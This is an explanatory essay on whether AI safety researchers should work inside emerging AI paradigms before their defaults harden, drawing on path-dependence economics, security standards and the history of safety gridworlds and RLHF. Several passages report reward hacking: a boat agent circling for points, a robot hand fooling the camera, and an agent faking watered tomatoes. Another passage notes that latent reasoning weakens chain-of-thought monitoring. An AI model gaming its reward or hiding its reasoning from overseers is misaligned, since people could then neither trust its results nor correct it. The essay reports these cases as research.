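# Placing AI safety research inside emerging paradigms before their conventions are fixed

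## What does it mean to place safety research inside an emerging AI paradigm?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, and how to limit the damage when they don't. Most of it concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. But developers have changed how they build AI before, and a safety method that works well for one kind of system may work poorly for the next. Safety researchers therefore have to choose which kind of AI to work on and when to start.

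Suppose a researcher has two years to spend. She could study today's language models for signs of deception or build better monitors for them. Or she could join a group building a new kind of system, one small enough that its members still argue over how to evaluate the system and what records to keep. One sensible proposal might become standard practice there, though it might also come to nothing if the new system fails.

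Researchers outside safety already move into emerging paradigms. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying language models when he left Brown University to found Overworld, a company that builds AI for navigating simulated worlds. He felt that the only work left on LLMs was in applications. A safety researcher would move for a different reason, which is the chance to influence a paradigm's conventions before they are fixed.

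### The basic terms

A *paradigm* is a shared way of building frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day. It includes the architecture (the layout of the network), the training method, the tools and the standards of success. Today's example is the transformer, a network design from 2017, trained first on text and then by reward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, defines the paradigm more broadly, to include any approach that scales up computation and data for learning and search.

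A *default* is the option developers use unless they have a reason not to. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, provides a clear example. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced a collection of practice problems that all shared one interface. A learning program calls the function reset() to begin an attempt and step() to take an action, and step() returns what happened and how much reward the action earned.

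*Hardening* is when a default becomes hard to change because tools, skills, data and products come to depend on it. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on Gym's maintained successor, describes Gym as the de facto standard of its field and notes how easily researchers could build a new environment that worked with existing algorithms. By June 2026, Gym's reset() and step() calls had spread to OpenEnv, an open-source project for training language-model agents that write code or browse the web. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* advertises these calls as "familiar". The interface may have lasted because it was good, and its age alone doesn't show how hard it would be to change. According to the same announcement, though, OpenEnv leaves the definition of rewards to other software, so the question of how to score an agent, which matters more for safety, is still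 open even though the interface has hardened. OpenEnv is also young, and Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* gives its latest stable version as 0.4.1.

*Early entry* means doing safety research inside a candidate paradigm before it is dominant, to influence its defaults. Writing the first safety benchmark for a new family of robot-control models would be an example. *Deepening* means continuing safety research on today's leading systems, for example by improving the monitors that read a deployed model's reasoning.

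### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of developing an AI model. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other material from across the internet. In *pre-training*, a neural network is trained on billions or trillions of these examples. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, with a numerical weight on every connection. For text, the network predicts the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Most leading networks are transformers, which use a mechanism called "attention" to identify the parts of the input that matter most for predicting each word. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a *base model*, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably do what a user asks.

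*Post-training* makes the base model useful. Developers fine-tune it on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning. Some rewards reflect people's preferences between answers. Others depend on how well the model does at a task, such as a maths problem or a programming exercise. A *grader* (a program, another model or a person) scores each attempt, and an algorithm changes the weights to make successful strategies more likely. Common algorithms learn from the contrast between attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing when every attempt fails or every one succeeds, as Barber and Denain explain in an account of the field for the research organisation Epoch AI.

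A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has made these chains long and effective. Developers adopted them because they improve answers, but they also turned out to help with oversight, since a person or a second model can read the steps and sometimes catch a plan that the answer alone would not reveal. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can learn what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought.

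According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. The newest systems are still built in the same broad stages. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

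### Three candidates

A *training environment* is a set of tasks, tools and a scoring rule in which an AI agent practises and earns reward. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the agent must build a table of revenue by region from raw data. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. The 18 people they interviewed, from AI labs and companies that build environments, consistently named resistance to *reward hacking* as a key mark of quality. Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. For instance, an agent told to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Practitioners have not agreed on where an "environment" ends and a "task" begins, which suggests that other conventions are unsettled too.

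New architectures change the network itself. An ordinary transformer passes information through its stack of layers once for each word it writes. A design with *recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer, passes it through the same layers several times. This allows more *latent reasoning*, which is multi-step reasoning done in the model's internal numbers and not written out as text. *Astra* (Reece, 2026) describes a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra uses such a design. The safety worry is that an overseer who relies on the chain of thought sees less of the reasoning if more of it happens before any word appears.

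A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A robot with a good one could predict, before touching a cup, that the cup will tip. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes such models as internal simulators in which developers can refine an agent's behaviour before deploying it. People use the term in fields ranging from robotics to video games. ABC News reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who founded the world-model company World Labs, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today".

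These candidates differ in how much of the current paradigm they change. With training environments, developers keep the transformer and its pre-training and add more varied practice on top. Recurrent depth changes the network's internal architecture but leaves most of the training recipe usable. Some world-model programmes aim to replace the paradigm. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, regards large language models as a dead end. Other world models fit inside the existing paradigm. One that simulates a warehouse, for example, could serve as a training environment for an agent built on a language model.

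Even a paradigm that replaced the current one would keep parts of it. The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI systems to species on an evolutionary tree, with neural networks near the root, deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) further up, and transformers on a later branch. LeCun's programme splits off at the transformer branch but keeps deep learning. A safety researcher can usefully ask how far down the tree a split occurs, because a method that depends only on the shared trunk is more likely to survive it.

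### What an early entrant could shape

Interfaces are the most obvious target for safety researchers. Someone who helps write the interface between an agent and its training environment can make sure that inspectors can see the agent's full sequence of actions, not just the final result. Scoring rules come next. A grader might only reward passing a test, or it might also penalise an agent for tampering with the test to pass. Benchmarks steer effort less directly, because developers work on what they can compare. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety, since errors can also enter through memory, planning or later updates. If the only benchmark measured accuracy, developers would have little reason to look for those errors.

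Another convention is what developers log and publish. If a team training a looped transformer discards the internal values from each pass to save storage, nobody can study them later. Publication matters especially for training environments. Barber and Denain describe a market for these that operates largely in private, so one company's discovery of a broken grader may never reach another. The convention that is hardest to pin down is which design options engineers consider normal. The first successful teams may treat unreadable reasoning as routine, which would leave later critics to argue for an exception, or as a choice that anyone who wants it must justify.

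Outsiders can do some of this by publishing benchmarks or submitting proposals to open-source projects. Shaping logging and internal scoring rules usually requires working inside the organisation, so early entry in the full sense means joining it.

### The two cases and the four quantities

The argument for early entry is that defaults are easier to change before they become established. At that stage, one person can change a default by persuading a few colleagues or by being the first to write the code. Later, the same change may require rebuilding tools, retraining staff and giving up performance that customers expect. A good default can also remain useful after its author leaves, because later developers adopt it whether or not they care about safety.

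Deepening safety work on the current paradigm has the advantage that researchers can study real systems. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and expect the current paradigm to last for the foreseeable future, so they concentrate on measures that developers could quickly apply to today's methods. They also note that a safeguard is much easier to design when researchers know how the dangerous capability will arise. An early entrant to a new paradigm has only a prototype to test, and its failures may be nothing like those of the finished system. Early entry also risks a *capability side effect*, the speed-up in AI capabilities that a piece of safety work causes. A skilled newcomer who fixes the graders of a struggling paradigm may help it become dominant, even if it is harder to oversee than what came before. But Shah and colleagues concede that many of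 their plans will no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm displaces the present one.

Whether to place safety research inside an emerging paradigm depends on how likely the paradigm is to become dominant, how open its defaults are to change, how much current safety work transfers to it, and what researchers who joined later could still change. *Transfer* is the share of a research result's value that remains when the result is applied to a different kind of AI.

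A rough inequality shows how they interact. Let *p* be the chance that the candidate wins, *D* the value of two years of deepening if it does not, and *t* the share of that value that transfers if it does. Let *E* be what the researcher could change by entering the candidate early, which depends on how open its defaults are, and *L* what she could still change by arriving late. Early entry is the better choice when

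*p* × (*E* − *L*) > *D* × (1 − *p* + *p* × *t*).

For a candidate with a 20% chance of winning and transfer of one half, the right-hand side is 0.9 *D*, so the advantage of arriving early, *E* − *L*, has to be at least 4.5 times *D*. If transfer falls to a tenth, the multiple drops only to 4.1. At an 80% chance of winning, the same fall in transfer more than halves the multiple, from 0.75 to 0.35. Disputes about transfer therefore matter much more for likely candidates than for long shots. The inequality leaves out the capability side effect. It also counts early work on a losing candidate as worthless, which understates its value if the researcher learned something there.

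Estimates of *p* are crude. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a thing's expected remaining life grows with its age. Transformers are nine years old, so the essay's estimate is about nine more years before an advance of similar size, with a 25% chance of one within three. The chance of a successor within *n* years can be written as *n*/(*n* + 9), which reproduces those figures and gives 18% over the two years of the imagined project. That 18% is split among all the possible replacements, and the rule uses no information about AI except the transformer's age. Adoption is hardly in doubt for training environments, because the leading labs already use them. The decision there depends on how open the defaults are and how long they will stay open.

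How much a researcher who joins late could change depends partly on how quickly labs would switch paradigms. The same essay predicts that if progress with language models stalled, the labs would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, then carry on scaling. A researcher who waited to see which proposal won would find defaults that somebody had chosen years earlier in a much smaller project. That favours joining early only if those defaults survive the move into a large lab, and a lab with its own graders, logging and habits may well replace them.

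## Why do technical defaults become hard to change, and can insiders change them early?

Since the 1980s, economists have studied why technical defaults become hard to change, using the term *path dependence*. A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of past events, not only on present conditions. *Lock-in* is the point after which ordinary individual choices no longer shift the outcome. Most of the evidence comes from old technologies such as typewriters and railways, and economists still disagree about how to interpret it.

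### An urn with two balls

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw. If *r* of the *n* balls are red, red's expected share after the next draw is (*r* + *r*/*n*)/(*n* + 1), which simplifies to *r*/*n*. The expected share therefore stays at its starting value, although the actual share varies before it settles.

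If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, red's expected final share is 50%. One extra red ball at the start raises it to 67%. Adding that ball when the urn already holds 50 of each raises the expected share only to 50.5%. The early ball has more than 30 times the effect, but red still ends up in the minority one time in four.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, compared the spread of typewriter keyboards to a generalised urn of this kind. In the simple urn, both colours keep some share, but if the leading colour's advantage grows strongly enough as it spreads, one colour eventually takes over completely, and nobody can tell at the outset which it will be.

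The urn model leaves out most of what people do when they choose a technology. Red and blue are equally good, so the process can't settle on the worse one. Nobody in the model looks ahead or can arrange for everyone to switch together.

### Arthur's competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur models people who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they arrive in random order, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Puffert's survey of the field, *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical version. Someone who prefers A initially gets 10 units of benefit from A and 8 from B, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add one unit to its value.

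A lead of 20 adoptions is then enough to cancel a preference worth two units. Once either technology is further ahead than that, everyone chooses it, even people who would otherwise prefer the other. Until then, the lead is a random walk in which each adoption is equally likely to move it one step either way. By the standard formulas for random walks, lock-in takes about 400 adoptions on average, and a technology that is four adoptions ahead has about a 60% chance of winning.

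That 60% is the same whether the lead of four appears at the tenth adoption or the three-hundredth. An intervention in the urn loses value because the urn fills up, whereas in Arthur's model the opportunity closes when one side gets far enough ahead, so a latecomer to a close contest can still affect the result. After lock-in, small inducements have no effect. Once A leads by 100, even B's natural supporters get eight units more from A, and the gap widens with every new adopter. In the working-paper version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) concluded that timing becomes "all-important" for a government that wants to favour one technology. He added that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to determine, so a government could back the wrong one.

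Arthur used different figures to show how people who each choose sensibly can end up with the worse technology. In this example, everyone has the same preferences, and technology B starts out worse but improves three times as fast.

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Benefit from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person takes A because it gives them 10 units, compared with 4 from B. That makes A slightly better for the second person, so nobody ever adopts B. A hundred adopters of A receive a total of 1,495 units, while a hundred adopters of B would have received 1,885. But B is better for the group only if more than 61 people eventually adopt it.

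Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, objected that real people would act to prevent this. If somebody owned B, they could pay early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. On the figures above, matching A's offer to the first 20 users would cost 63 units, and the gain from getting a hundred people onto B is 390. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that early users who expected a hundred others to follow would choose B without any payment. That is true if existing users benefit when new ones join, as they do with a telephone network. But Arthur assumed that each user's version is frozen at the time of choice, so the first user of B would get 4 units however many people followed.

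Their objection is weaker for many defaults that safety researchers care about. Nobody owns a logging convention, for example, so nobody can subsidise its early users and charge the later ones. The benefits may also go to outside inspectors or the public, while the team that keeps the logs pays for the storage.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard layout is the best-known example of lock-in. By David's account, the printer Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to it by trial and error while trying to stop his typewriter's typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors soon found ways to avoid jams altogether. Some sold a layout whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Even so, the industry was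 converging on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught on Remington's keyboard from the start. He names three conditions for lock-in. The first is technical interrelatedness, since a typewriter was worth little without a typist who knew its layout. The second is economies of scale, since each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and each new machine made the skill more useful. The third is that investment in the skill was nearly irreversible. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the layout typists knew. In AI too, skills or habits may make a default hard to change, even where the code is easy to rewrite.

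David also claimed that QWERTY was the wrong standard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which supposedly showed that the cost of retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard was recovered within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They also discovered that Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, had led the team behind the Navy study. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Either way, the gain is probably too small to justify retraining.

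That rules out the dramatic version of the story but doesn't explain how QWERTY won. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's evidence about who taught touch typing. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists, but did not show that any did in the years that mattered. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argued that QWERTY was the product of creative design and not an accident. But a deliberate choice can still start a path-dependent process. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, explained that by "historical accident" he meant only that the people who made the key choice gave little weight to the consequences that matter to us now. Sholes may have designed his keyboard carefully without thinking about touch typists.

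### Is lock-in ever inefficient?

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the *first degree*, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the *second degree*, people made the best choice they could with what they knew, but later regretted it when it was expensive to reverse. In the *third degree*, the outcome is inefficient and was avoidable, because people knew of a feasible alternative whose benefits exceeded its costs. They regard only the third as a market failure, and argue that nobody has documented a convincing case of it in private markets.

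Their best example is the contest between two video cassette formats, Betamax and VHS. If early leads were decisive, Betamax's two-year head start should have protected it, but it lost because VHS tapes ran longer. An early Betamax cassette held one hour, too little for a film or a football game. Laboratory evidence also supports their view. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) cites an experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between competing platforms. In sixty runs they never got stuck on the inferior one, even when it had a substantial head start. This is good evidence that a head start alone doesn't produce lock-in. But the participants didn't have to discard ten years of training or rebuild a factory to switch, and David's account centres on those obstacles.

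Puffert's strongest counterexample is the British railways' use of small, antiquated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Scott, cited by Puffert, estimates that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned a 24% return for society. But collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulation required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The change came only after the government nationalised the railways and mines. Puffert is cautious about calling this third-degree path dependence because nobody has worked out what it would have cost to change the ownership rules sooner.

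David replied that the sceptics assume markets end up near the best outcome unless someone proves otherwise, and he saw no reason why only their opponents should have to produce quantitative evidence. That is a fair objection, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss in a particular case. The historical record suggests that early choices often persist, but that serious and lasting inefficiency is harder to demonstrate. Such inefficiency is most plausible where many parties would have to switch together and none gains by switching first.

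A safety researcher has reason to act early even without third-degree path dependence. In second-degree path dependence, a default that everyone later regrets, but that nobody finds worth replacing, could still do harm for decades. Acting early is difficult in this case because, by definition, nobody knew at the time of the choice that the default was the worse option.

### Influence before knowledge

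David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma* in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it easily but can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is part of so much else that changing it is slow and expensive. Early entry deals with only half of the dilemma, because a researcher can influence a team's defaults without knowing which of them will matter in ten years.

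The British railway engineer George Stephenson had great early influence over track gauge, but he just continued his previous practice. He had worked on a mining tramway whose rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used the same gauge on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. More than half of the world's railways now use it. Puffert notes that a rival team bidding for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and that many engineers today would prefer something broader than Stephenson's gauge. Builders elsewhere tried other gauges without foreseeing how much traffic would cross between regions, and by the 1870s North America had six in widespread use. North American railways standardised fairly quickly once traffic between regions grew, but Spain still has its own gauge, and conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

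Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For an early entrant, that means starting with defaults that keep later choices open, such as version numbers in an interface or complete records of what a system did. These are useful under many guesses about what will go wrong. A rule against one particular failure is a riskier use of early effort, because that failure may never occur in the mature technology.

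### The hardware lottery

The available computer chips also help make defaults in AI research hard to change. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, named this the "hardware lottery" in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had the important ingredients by the end of the 1980s, including the standard training algorithm, but the networks needed huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and the general-purpose processors of the time were poor at that. Graphics processors (GPUs), which companies had developed mainly for video games, turned out to be much better suited. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise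 cats and other objects, while a paper a year later reported doing the same task with two such cores and four GPUs. Deep learning took off soon afterwards. An idea that needs a different kind of chip is now hard to pursue. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and few companies will spend that on an architecture nobody has shown to work.

Training and funding can have a similar effect. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that scientists invest years in mastering one set of methods, that reviewers judge new work by the standards of the old, and that funders prefer projects that applicants can already show are feasible. Mabrok's evidence is a set of historical cases chosen to illustrate the thesis, and for most of them nobody knows whether the neglected alternative would have been better. Hooker's essay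 has some of the same weakness, since we only hear about unlucky ideas that somebody later rescued. Her neural network case is more persuasive, because the same methods did badly on one kind of hardware and well on another.

Hooker's hardware lottery argument implies that insiders can change only some defaults. Someone on a small architecture team may persuade colleagues to save a model's internal values or to run a safety test before each release. She is much less likely to win support for a more transparent design that runs at a tenth of the speed on existing GPUs. If a safer option runs poorly on the available hardware, colleagues will probably reject it however early she argues for it.

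### Two late security fixes

People in AI safety often argue that late fixes are difficult, and they often cite computer security, where engineers have repeatedly had to add protection to systems already in use. Two such efforts had very different results.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, whose routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses each network can reach. Engineers published the first version of BGP in June 1989, and it had no way to check whether a network was entitled to announce an address. In April 1997 a faulty router at a small American provider announced routes to much of the internet and attracted other networks' traffic, which it could not deliver. Stephen Kent and colleagues published a detailed design for cryptographically signed routes in 2000. In 2012 the internet's standards body published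 the framework now in use, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which lets the holder of an address block publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Doug Madory and Job Snijders reported that these records did not cover more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older and still dominant kind of internet address, until May 2024, 35 years after the first version of BGP.

This fix is only partial, because the signed record identifies the network where a route may begin but doesn't protect the rest of the path. An attacker can still pretend to be a neighbour of the rightful network. A 2017 standard called BGPsec protects the whole path, but hardly anyone uses it. The incentives resemble those of the British coal railways. A network that signs its records gains protection only as other networks check them, and BGPsec needs every network along a path to take part.

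The BGP case shows that a late fix can be very slow, but an early one might have been difficult too. In 1989, routers had little computing power to spare for cryptography, a patent covered the leading signature method in the United States, and no organisation certified who held which addresses. An insider who insisted on signed routes might have delayed the protocol or driven its users to a simpler competitor. It would have been more realistic to ask for a place in the format to be reserved for signatures.

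The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, such as a company's files or a calendar. When Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024, it had no standard method of *authorization*, the step in which a server checks what a connecting program may do. This mattered less for the many early servers that ran on the user's own computer, but it became a serious gap as developers began to offer servers over the internet. Four months later, the revision of 26 March 2025 added authorization based on OAuth, the system behind "sign in with" buttons on websites. OpenAI announced the same day that it would adopt the protocol.

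Aaron Parecki, an editor of the OAuth standard who did not work at Anthropic, argued in April 2025 that the protocol's first authorization scheme made each tool server also do the job of a login service. The revision of 18 June separated the two roles, partly in response to his criticism. Within seven months of its release, the protocol had an authorization scheme and its maintainers had fixed the scheme's main design flaw.

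Practice changed more slowly than the specification, which leaves authorization optional. In 2025, the security company Astrix examined more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 88% needed some kind of credential, but 53% relied on long-lived static keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures show that changing the standard was not enough to change what most developers did by default, although they don't measure how quickly practice was improving, and many of the servers were hobby projects.

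Age explains some of the contrast, since MCP had far fewer users in March 2025 than BGP had in 1997. But MCP also had a single steward who could publish a new version, and a mature security standard to borrow from. Most importantly, a server that checks its callers is immediately safer, whatever other servers do. The advantage of arriving early (*E* − *L* in the inequality for early entry) was therefore small for MCP's specification. It is likely to be larger for defaults that resemble BGP, where a fix works only if many independent organisations adopt it, and for defaults where the first company to adopt a fix loses ground to its competitors.

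### Outsiders in the laboratory

These cases all concern what happens after a default is chosen. Other research has tested whether an outsider who joins a laboratory can influence choices as scientists make them. Erik Fisher, a science policy scholar, spent about three years in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado at Boulder in the early 2000s. He described the approach in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), written with Roop Mahajan, the engineer who directed the laboratory, and the philosopher Carl Mitcham. "Midstream" means the research stage, after funders have chosen a project but before regulators or customers see a product. "Modulation" means small adjustments to decisions researchers are already making.

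The method is a structured conversation, repeated regularly during the work. The visitor asks a researcher what decision she faces, what considerations affect it, what the alternatives are and what each might lead to. The visitor has no authority over the project. Describing a routine choice aloud is meant to help researchers notice options they had overlooked, and sometimes take one.

From 2009, the Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR), funded by the US National Science Foundation, extended the method to 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia. Ten doctoral students each studied two laboratories, usually for about twelve weeks per laboratory. Fisher and his colleagues reported new research ideas and changes in experimental set-ups, materials, safety practices and waste disposal. Daan Schuurbiers, who worked in laboratories in Delft and Arizona, found that the conversations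 led researchers to think more critically about the wider context of their work (*What Happens in the Lab*, 2011). He treated this reflection as an outcome in its own right.

These studies make it credible that a visitor with no formal power can alter everyday decisions in a willing laboratory, but they are weak measurements of effect. The laboratories agreed to take part, so they were probably more open than most. The person who held the conversations usually also recorded what changed and judged whether the conversations had caused it, which makes it easy to credit the visit with changes that would have happened anyway. Greater reflection also does not necessarily make a product safer, and the published accounts give little information about whether new practices outlasted the visit or spread to other laboratories.

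Unlike the STIR visitors, an alignment researcher who joined an AI team could write the code for a new logging tool or evaluation herself. If colleagues built on it, the interrelatedness that David described would help keep it in place. But the STIR visitors mostly helped scientists see choices they could change with little sacrifice, whereas a safety researcher may at some point ask her team to accept a slower system or a later release.

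## What happened when alignment researchers moved early in the past?

In 2016 the most impressive AI systems learned by trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and other agents were learning to play video games and move simulated robots. Alignment researchers who wanted to run experiments expected more powerful AI to develop from systems like these, so they began designing safety tests for them.

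### Safety tests for game-playing agents

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recast worries about advanced AI as problems that machine learning researchers could study right away. Their running example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its reward only concerned dirt, or hack its reward by covering its camera so that it saw no mess. It might learn about electrical sockets by poking a wet mop into one. Habits it picked up in an office might be dangerous in a factory. Its owner would not have time to check everything it did, a problem that Amodei and his co-authors called *scalable oversight*.

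OpenAI soon had a real case of reward hacking. It had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

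DeepMind's safety team turned such problems into test software. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017) contains eight small grid worlds, each designed to test for one kind of failure. The agent receives a visible reward, while the software keeps a hidden score of how well the agent does what its designers want. In one world the agent must water tomatoes, but it can also step on a square that makes every tomato look watered to it. An agent that stays on that square earns a high reward and a low hidden score. Leike's team tried two of the best learning algorithms of the day, and neither solved the eight problems satisfactorily.

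For Safety Gym (2019), Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI built simulated robots that had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without hitting hazards. They also proposed that, by default, environments should report safety violations as a *cost*, separate from the reward, and agents should earn as much reward as they can while keeping their average cost under a fixed limit. Designers who combine reward and cost into one number have to guess how large to make the penalty for violations. If it is too small, the agent will be reckless, and if it is too large, the agent may learn to stay still. With a limit, the algorithm can set the penalty itself, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise.

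This proposal didn't fit the existing convention in OpenAI Gym, whose step() function returned a single reward. Safety Gym therefore had to put the cost in a field for miscellaneous information, which ordinary learning algorithms ignored. Researchers at Peking University later built a successor to Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium (2023), in which step() returns the cost separately. But in Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, step() still doesn't return a separate cost.

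A bigger setback was that the frontier moved to language models. Richard Ngo, who worked on DeepMind's safety team and later at OpenAI, describes DeepMind's earlier expectations in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). In 2018 and 2019, the few people there who thought seriously about human-level AI believed that it would need a real or simulated body. One team was developing a virtual world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat each other. The safety team's test worlds fitted those expectations, which turned out to be wrong.

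The test suites didn't carry over to chatbots, which don't cross grids or push boxes. The suites also assumed an agent that starts out knowing nothing. A gridworld agent can't learn that people mind broken vases unless its reward accounts for them, whereas a language model's training text already covers this. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks that models trained on human writing understand human values "fairly innately". Such models may still fail to act on that understanding.

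The concepts lasted better than the software. When labs began training language models with reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, reward hacking returned, and researchers still used the 2016 term for it. The gridworlds' distinction between a visible reward and a hidden score also fits these cases well. Researchers who choose the wrong paradigm early can therefore still produce something useful, although in this case it was mostly vocabulary and experience.

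### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human preferences, a method from the same period, carried over to language models and became a default. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge by eye but can't easily define with a formula, such as a backflip.

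The agent starts by moving more or less at random. The software shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and the person picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give clips scores that fit the person's choices. If two clips score *a* and *b*, the estimated chance that the person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

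If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises a clip's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learns through reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model. As its behaviour changes, the person compares new clips. Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time.

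A weakness showed up immediately when OpenAI also tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This can happen because a reward model learns what people approve of, which is sometimes the wrong behavior.

Paul Christiano explained his reasons for the project in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in how it might fail later. He wanted a working version as a foundation for methods in which AI assistants help people judge work they could not judge alone. Leike and others at DeepMind proposed a similar plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They would train a reward model on users' feedback, use it to train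 an agent, and have that agent help people evaluate the next one.

Language took several years. A prototype in mid-2017, using an older kind of network, did not look worth scaling up. Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI finished a first version on GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, whose recipe other companies then followed. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors next ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language model practised on new prompts by reinforcement learning. For each answer it earned

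*r* − *β* × log(*q*/*q*₀),

where *r* is the reward model's score, *q* is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, and *q*₀ is the probability that it gave before this last stage. The number *β* sets the penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. Without that penalty, training tends to find strange text that the reward model overrates.

Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method, now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), spread quickly. DeepMind used it in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow, Anthropic for the assistants that led to Claude, and OpenAI for ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had doubted that it would work, but Ngo quotes him as later saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Companies have since changed the details,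 for instance by having AI models make many of the comparisons, but post-training still normally includes training on preferences between answers.

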